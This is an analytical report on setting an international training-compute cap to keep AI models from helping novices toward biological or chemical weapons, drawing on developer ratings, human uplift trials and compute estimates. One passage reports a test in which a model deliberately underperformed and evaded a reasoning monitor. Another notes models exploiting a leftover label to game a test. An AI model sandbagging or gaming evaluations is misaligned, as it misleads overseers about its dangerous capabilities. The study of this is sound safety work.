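In September, Anthropic used firmer wording in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Taken literally, this means that the model has crossed the novice threshold, which Anthropic had declined to say about Opus 4.

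Judging whether Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends mostly on expert opinion. The experts who tested it thought it could do most of the relevant biological work, with narrow gaps. Some rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist, but none thought it matched a world-leading one. They found it similar to Mythos 5. Its main weaknesses were poor strategic judgement, a lack of expert-level ideas and mistakes that a user would find hard to notice.

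### Weaknesses in the evidence

The panel that assessed Mythos 5.1 was small, possibly fewer than ten experts, and only three gave their views on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. With three people, one person changing their mind can reverse the majority view. The rating covers both biological and chemical weapons, but much less evidence supports the chemical part.

Anthropic has also published no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological capabilities, though it gave the model to METR to test how well it can do AI research. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations itself, but that it also uses outside testers, whose findings contribute to its decisions on risk. This only partly addresses the gap, because readers can't judge findings they haven't seen. An independent group with access to the unpublished results could at least say whether those results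 support Anthropic's conclusion. SecureBio has already done this kind of review for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

OpenAI publishes summaries of SecureBio's findings, which makes its ratings easier to check, although the summaries appear in OpenAI's own system cards. Both companies withhold some details because a full account of which questions a model answered well could help an attacker.

A model may also score low on a test despite having the ability, for example because the testers don't give it enough resources. In one test for CB-2, which involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50 at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.1. A few hours of a specialist's time would cost several times as much. Models often do better on hard problems with larger budgets, so the result may understate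 what a determined and well-funded team could get from the model.

A model could also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it held back in the biological tests, but it is a reason to trust low scores less than high ones.

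The tests for the Critical level are new and their thresholds are rough. OpenAI tested Astra on four of them, which ask a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra did not reach the threshold on any. OpenAI chose the thresholds after internal discussion and, for the three newest tests, a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says choosing them was difficult. It is also retiring two older tests. In one, some versions of the model worked out how many correct answers to look for from a label the testers had left in the computer environment.

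Several of the developers' evaluation choices make a model look more dangerous. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it rates a model High. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the best score any version of the model achieved during training, and trial participants usually had access to Claude without safeguards. These choices make sense for a company deciding whether to add protections, but they also mean that a model may be rated High or CB-1 before it gives a novice much real help.

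The burden of proof is reversed for the higher thresholds, Critical and CB-2, where the developer rates a model below the threshold until there is strong enough evidence that the model has reached it. The tests that could provide this evidence are few, new and dependent on judgement. So the published ratings are probably more likely to overstate how much models help novices than how much they help with novel weapons.

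### Which finding a cap needs

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for adding safeguards, because a developer can remove them later if it was wrong about the danger. A cap is much harder to reverse and affects everyone who would have used the forbidden models, so governments would reasonably want better evidence before adopting one. The best evidence from developers is Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. OpenAI still described its High ratings as precautionary in September 2026, fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT agent.

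A cap permits every model below it, so a drafter choosing its level needs a model that almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability. Mythos 5.1 has crossed the novice threshold, so the cap must be lower than Mythos 5.1's compute. How much lower is unclear, because any of the models released between Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1 might have been the first to cross. The cap should therefore be below the compute of a model for which somebody has ruled out the capability, with some margin.

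Among the models in the first table, only Claude Sonnet 4 meets this standard, and the evidence about it is limited. Anthropic's decision relied partly on the small planning trial, which used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. Anthropic expected that more testing would not change its conclusion. But OpenAI warns in its system cards that any evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, further training or new software may later improve its performance. A model judged safe in May 2025 may therefore be more useful to an attacker now, even though its original training compute is the same.

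The system cards also omit training compute in FLOP, the figure a drafter needs most, though they describe the training data and methods. A treaty body would have to require developers to disclose training compute alongside their test results, or else rely on outside estimates.

OpenAI treats novice uplift as an open question. It notes in both of its 2026 system cards that further studies of people working in real laboratories "may ultimately change this conclusion". If those studies found that novices gained little from current models, OpenAI could lower its ratings, and a cap based on novice uplift could be set higher than the ratings now suggest.

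## What trials with people show

In trials using the models of 2025, novices with a model did much better than novices without one at answering hard biology questions and writing laboratory procedures on a computer, but at most slightly better in a real laboratory. No published laboratory trial appears to have used the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled a way of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. (LLM stands for large language model.) Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological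 subjects.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each task but no instructions or human help, so they had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

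Three of the five tasks formed the core of the workflow. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three. The rates below for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA task (core) | 16% | 18% |
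| Virus task (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed the core, four with models and five without. The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four.

The smaller measures mostly favoured the models. The model group had higher completion rates on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members got through. The step results overlap, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on that task just missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended nearly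 every session (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial had too little statistical power to detect a moderate effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed it. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

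Larger effects are harder to reconcile with the data. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The top of that interval would still be a large improvement, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. A treaty body might not consider that gain modest after multiplying it by the number of people with basic technical training.

It is also unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the danger from novices. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants had only four hours of training in using models, could not study outside the sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. Four in ten people in the model group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues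 warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### The same generation of models at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks that people did entirely on a computer ("in silico"). SecureBio ran the study jointly with Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data. The study used eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

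Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the long coding problems, each either with or without models. Overall, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

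| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The scores are low because participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and guessing rarely works. The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the study was designed to give novices ample time. The comparison that matters for uplift is between the two groups of novices, and it doesn't have this problem.

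Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that models would have helped most with finding it. If they are right, much of the help that novices got from models in 2025 was with finding and interpreting the right sources. This result is less reliable than the others, however, because the researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions.

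The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports an effect of similar size for a task closer to laboratory work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts who used models to write procedures for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores procedures from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It then had some of the procedures carried out in a laboratory to validate the scores.

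Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* made this result sound stronger by treating an odds ratio of 4.7 as a ratio of probabilities, saying a novice was "almost five times more likely" to succeed. The two ratios are close only when success is rare. If half of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 82% of the model group had, or 1.6 times the internet group's rate. Testing a selection of the procedures in a laboratory also doesn't show whether the novices who wrote them could carry them out.

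Transformer quotes AISI as finding in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. The statement doesn't establish how often novices would have succeeded without AI, so its apparent conflict with the Active Site trial may not be real. More than half of that trial's internet group managed cell culture without AI. AISI said it hoped to publish more of this work. Its more recent study, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), tested AI agents working alone, so it doesn't measure what novices can do.

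### Why both results can hold

Chance does not fully explain the difference between the laboratory and desk-based results. If models had multiplied the odds of completing Active Site's core tasks by 4.16, as Zhang and colleagues estimated for desk-based work, about 23% of the model group would have finished. The upper limit of the trial's confidence interval is about 17%. The low end of their estimate is still consistent with the trial, so the true effects could be closer together than the headline figures.

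The more important difference is what participants had to produce. On a computer-based test, a model's answer can be the finished product, so a novice can get the marks by copying it. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Novices evidently ignored or spoiled some good answers. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out what the model suggests, and someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones may spend a week following a bad one.

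Low completion rates also hide partial help. Participants counted as successful only if they succeeded at all three core tasks, so doing better at cell culture made little difference to the final result if the same person then got stuck on the DNA task, as most people in both groups did. So few people finished that two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

Both studies used models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain why the results differ. But their age limits what a drafter can learn from either study now, and the laboratory result may be the more outdated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the Active Site trial for SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation. They read participants' conversations with models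 and compared them with the participants' notebooks.

The reanalysis focuses on the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded. The 12 who did are 41% of that group, about twice the 21% success rate that the original count implied.

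Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

That seems likely, but 41% is an upper estimate, as they acknowledge. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case the others would have done worse even with perfect advice. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the DNA task. That is a third of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. They would still have had to complete the virus task, which most participants failed.

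### Attack plans graded by experts

Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger planning trial, in which they asked non-specialists to write plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. They tested a model that Amazon had not yet released. Earlier studies had each used their own definitions of "novice" and "uplift", so Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues wanted to fix both definitions in advance (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026).

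Participants in the biological and chemical parts of the study had to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant field, but could have no more than an unfinished undergraduate major or minor, or equivalent experience. This excluded people with a finished degree in biology or chemistry. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold includes them, so a negative result is weaker evidence about CB-1 than it might seem. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants, including 137 for chemistry and 139 for biology.

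In each field, one group planned with only a search engine and a second planned with the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues could separately measure whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing who had used the model.

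The model counted as giving material uplift if it raised scores on at least one measure by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10% of the scale. The improvement had to appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. The model met this standard only for radiological plans. Biology showed the least uplift of any field. In chemistry, the model gave some help with the operational side when people revised their plans, but no measurable help with the science.

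Yet experts rated the model's instructions at least as good as an expert's for 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. A model can evidently give expert-level instructions without making plans measurably better than those of people with a search engine. This is a reason not to base a cap only on the quality of a model's answers.

The study's rule for material uplift is too strict for the study to show that models give novices no dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons. A model that helped people a great deal with new plans but not at all with old ones would not meet it. With about 45 people in each group and a correction for testing many measures at once, the study could also miss small improvements. It tested one company's unreleased model, and nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are untested. Anthropic's much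 smaller trial found that Opus 4 more than doubled scores on written plans. The two studies used different models, tasks and marking schemes, so comparing their results does not show which is closer to the truth.

Earlier models seem to have helped less. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND study that found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without models from the summer of 2023. Such studies differ too much from one another for a drafter to work out when uplift began by comparing their results over time.

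### Whether tacit knowledge still stops novices

These results relate to an older argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If making a biological weapon depends heavily on this skill, a model that only produces text can give a novice only limited help, however well it answers questions.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they list what people need to succeed at a technical project, and they think a model can put all of it into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from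 synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people toward biological weapons.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, the dangerous level lies at or below the models of 2024, and a cap would have to be lower than developers' own ratings suggest. But they tested only the models' instructions, which no novice tried to follow, and they knew what to ask and could recognise a correct reply. The Active Site trial, which used stronger models and reported its results two months later, is direct evidence that good answers to an expert's questions may not be enough to get a novice through the work. The explosives case shows that one determined person could learn difficult chemistry, but not that most people could learn to handle living material.

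On the other side, Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which a model cannot get from reading the internet. Some readers thought the Active Site trial confirmed this view, because access to models that beat experts on written tests had not increased the number of novices who could finish the work. Participants' opinions also fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used models found them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

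The results for individual tasks fit the tacit knowledge explanation less well. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so it should be a good example of tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected, and it was also the task where models helped most. Models gave no advantage on the DNA task, which started with a problem on paper. So for 2025 models, wrong answers were at least as much of an obstacle as poor manual skill. This weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because developers can fix wrong answers.

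In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) group skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a procedure correctly and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only the basic skills, and they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 as evidence that these skills are attainable.

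Jia and colleagues' ordering is persuasive, but their argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route, which outsiders can't easily check because good evidence for it would be dangerous to publish. Students also learn with teachers beside them, while nobody in the Active Site trial had a teacher. Most people in that trial picked up the simpler skills within eight weeks, but very few completed the sequence. This fits Jia and colleagues' timetable, but it doesn't show whether the people who failed needed a few more months, better advice, or an expert's judgement.

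Stronger models may supply some of that judgement, though not yet reliably. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. Unlike an experienced scientist, a novice probably couldn't give such a hint. Trained researchers see a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

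### The trial that would settle it

Most of the recent evidence comes from tests of models alone, not of novices using them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests whether agents can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's newest model runs a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of experimental planning, comes with an explicit warning that it does not measure whether models improve results in the laboratory. In chemistry, the test presented in Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026) also assesses models' answers. Scale AI developed it with input from the US government's AI testing centre.

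To settle the matter, a trial would have to repeat Active Site's design, with harmless materials and judges who do not know which group each participant was in, but use the best models of late 2026 without safeguards. If 6.6% of the internet group again completed the core tasks, the trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. If a longer trial gave 30% of the internet group enough time to finish, about 110 people in each group would be enough. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial.

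Two additions would make the results far more useful. The first is a group given complete, correct instructions written by an expert. If these people also failed, hands-on skill would be the obstacle, and better text from a model would not remove it. If they succeeded while people using models failed, the obstacle would be the quality of the models' advice, which is likely to improve. Without this group, people would again disagree about what a null result means.

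The second is a group using the best model that a proposed cap would allow. The other groups could show whether frontier models help novices, but a cap makes sense only if frontier models help much more than permitted ones. If people did equally well with both, the cap would be too high, or the extra compute would not be what makes a model dangerous. If the frontier group did much better than all the others, the treaty's drafters would have the strongest evidence yet that the cap was in roughly the right place.

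Chemical weapons would need a separate trial, since none of the published laboratory work covers them. Active Site lists chemical synthesis and participants with more training, such as PhD students, among possible extensions of its method. Any such trial will be somewhat out of date by the time its results appear. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by the end of that year models no longer made several of the mistakes that had hindered its participants.

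## Setting the number and lowering it as training gets cheaper

Developers' reports and human trials identify models that may be dangerous, but a treaty has to state its cap in FLOP. The simplest way to choose the cap is to list the models that developers treat as past the chosen threshold, find the least compute used to train any of them, and set the cap some way below that amount. A cap above that amount would let somebody train an equivalent model.

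Under the novice criterion, the list begins with Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The safety margin has to allow for errors in the compute estimates and for abilities that the tests missed.

### Compute estimates for named models

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it from clues about a company's chips. *My picture of the present in AI* does this for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. With 300 megawatts, a company can run about 200,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations per second. Running them for three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Every input is a guess, and doubling any one doubles the result.

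The table gives the few usable figures for models from 2025. The scores come from *AI capabilities progress has sped up* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | Outside estimate | 139.3 |
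| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | 141.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative estimate by Epoch AI | 143.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | About 5 × 10^24 | Outside estimate | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | Outside estimate | 144.7 |

Opus 4 is the only model in the table that its developer treated as possibly past the novice threshold, and its compute estimate is the least certain. OpenAI's smaller High-rated models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, may have used less training compute, but their system card gives no figure.

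The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is useful because Anthropic released that model with ordinary safeguards. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic said the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025). At the price Scher and colleagues give, about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, that sum would buy a few times 10^25 FLOP. The true figure was probably lower, because their price is for newer chips that do more computation per dollar. For a developer as efficient as Anthropic, the novice threshold in early 2025 may therefore have been between a few times 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

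General capability scores don't narrow this range. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic ruled out as a source of dangerous help to novices, scored 142.3, less than a point below Opus 4. Each score is uncertain by several points.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave drafters a reason to lower their estimates. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also wrote that public estimates have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes post-training.

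A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have permitted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and it might permit future ones too. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The disclosure also makes the estimate for Opus 4 look too high. Kaplan's figure covers only 2026, but the remark about public estimates is more general. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, cut an earlier guess for the Opus 4 family by about three quarters in response, to roughly 7.5 × 10^25.

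However, Anthropic did not say which models were below 10^26 FLOP. Nesov points out that "most" could still be true if the Mythos and Fable models used more. These include the models that Anthropic treats as able to help novices, so the disclosure doesn't prove that anyone has trained such a model with less than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that a developer using the methods of late 2026 could match it with about 10^26.

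Anthropic has supported a lower regulatory threshold, 10^25 FLOP, since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This is a threshold for oversight, which governments can set cautiously with fairly little downside. Anthropic's support for it doesn't mean every model above 10^25 is dangerous.

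### How quickly the number goes out of date

A cap set at the right level would become too high over time, because algorithmic progress (improvements in methods and data) steadily reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C FLOP will take C / g^t FLOP after t years.

Estimates of g vary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, drawn from research on pretraining alone. A more recent estimate is about sixfold a year. The table shows how each rate lowers the compute needed for a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP.

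| Time since the capability first appeared | Threefold yearly gains | Sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 years | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Time for the requirement to halve | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |

A tenfold safety margin would last about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. The strictest published cap, 10^24 FLOP, is one hundredth of the starting figure in the table. It would block this capability for 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

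These rates might be too high for a world with a cap. Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, and developers found them while their runs were growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that a company's 2026 methods, used with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, match what its 2025 methods would have done with 10^26, which looks like roughly a threefold gain in efficiency. If the company had used only 10^25 FLOP in both years, the gain might be only 2.5-fold.

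Davidson thinks the difference is usually small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, when their runs have not grown much. If training efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.6 × 10^25 after two years instead of 1.1 × 10^25. A drafter could reasonably ignore that. The difference might be larger under a cap far below developers' current scale, since some of their best methods might help little with such small runs.

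### Copying a capability is cheaper than reaching it first

The rate also depends on whether it measures how much improved methods help the leading developer reach a new capability or how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls. Matching is usually easier because later developers know that the capability is possible, can read about some of the methods, and may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs.

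A cap against novice uplift has to be based on the compute needed to match a capability that already exists. This amount probably falls faster than a rate measured on pretraining alone suggests. Among models released between 2023 and 2025, the least compute needed to reach a given level on a general benchmark index fell more than tenfold a year at most levels. These figures depend heavily on a few models and on rough compute estimates, so they are better evidence that the rate can exceed threefold a year than of what the rate is.

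DeepSeek's models show the effect at a fixed amount of compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released eight months after DeepSeek-R1, took about as much compute to train but scored more than five points higher on Epoch AI's index. It also scored slightly higher than Opus 4, which came out four months earlier and used perhaps 40 times as much compute. That gap is probably smaller in reality, since the estimate for Opus 4 seems too high. Because the index measures general ability, a model that matches Opus 4 overall may still be worse at biology.

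### Working out a first number

A rough calculation from these figures starts with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4 and allows for a year and a half of algorithmic progress. That gives 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency triples each year and 1.0 × 10^25 if it grows sixfold. With a tenfold margin, the cap at the end of 2026 would be between 1 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the cap that Scher and colleagues chose for a different reason.

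If the estimate for Opus 4 is four times too high, the cap would have to be between about 3 × 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is as useful to a novice as Opus 4, applying the same tenfold margin to its training compute would give a cap of 4 × 10^23, before any allowance for progress since September 2025. So a cap that plausibly prevents novice uplift could be from about 10^23 to 3 × 10^24. A cap at the bottom of that range would forbid training another GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

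The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, and a tenfold margin may be too small. If the rule counted only pretraining compute, gains from post-training alone could use up that margin.

Better evidence would probably make the range much narrower. Testers could run the biological evaluations that developers use for frontier models on the best models trained with about 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Drafters would then know whether these models help novices, instead of inferring it from general scores and guesses about Opus 4.

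### Scheduled cuts

The most direct response to algorithmic progress is to keep lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the agreement's thresholds after it takes effect, but none of the four published caps appears to have a fixed timetable for cuts.

A simple timetable could start the cap at 10^24 FLOP and lower it threefold each year, to about 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after four. The cuts would not outlaw models already trained, so those made just before a cut would remain in use.

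Negotiators would also have to predict the rate of progress. If the cap fell threefold a year while the compute requirement fell sixfold, the effective compute of the best permitted model would double every year, and a tenfold margin would be gone in a little over three years. If progress were slower than expected, the treaty would forbid more and more harmless models. Governments would then have good reason to abandon the timetable, perhaps just before progress sped up again.

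Cuts based on measurement would probably work better. Each year, the treaty body could train models at the cap using the best methods it knew, then test whether they helped novices. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the body could afford several attempts. It would need to keep the models secure in case one turned out to be dangerous. It could underestimate what a company can do with secret methods, so it should keep a safety margin even after a reassuring result.

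Cuts to the cap are more likely to happen if they take effect automatically, unless the parties vote to stop them, than if each one needs a new agreement. Either way, each cut would make the cap harder to enforce.

### Restricting research into better methods

Scher and colleagues would also slow algorithmic progress. Their agreement would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. It would enforce the ban through legal prohibitions and through inspectors, who would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The ban is necessary to their plan because they expect models trained at their cap to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect.

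A research ban can't take back methods that people have already published, so the first few years of decline might happen anyway as developers apply what they know. The ban would also be hard to enforce because a researcher can test some ideas on a single machine, while a training run needs many chips for months. Whistleblowers are a good safeguard when a project needs a large staff, but AI is doing more and more of the research, and a small team with many AI agents would have fewer people who could report it.

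This is harder when the cap is meant to prevent AI help with weapons. A treaty against superintelligence can concentrate on research that makes the best models better, but this cap would also require restricting research that makes existing capabilities cheaper. Companies want that research for ordinary reasons, such as lowering the price of their products, and governments would be asking them to stop almost all work on training efficiency.

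Plan A, another proposed framework for an international agreement, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this assumption, because unmonitored chips could become dangerous much sooner than Plan A expects. Whether this is right depends on which level of capability counts as dangerous. For novice uplift, which developers have worried about since 2025, the argument looks strong, and a weapons treaty should probably not require anyone to publish efficient training methods.

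### Whether a cap slows research by itself

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress without a separate ban. Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement with Scher and others, looked for evidence of this in 36 innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total operations in the published experiments and the speed of the hardware.

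Many of the innovations took very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, although some needed a lot of hardware for short tests. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100 chips.

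A cap on individual training runs would do even less. Barnett considered limits on all the compute a researcher uses over some period, whereas a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would permit any number of smaller experiments. The GPT-2 limit is also hundreds of times lower than 10^24 FLOP.

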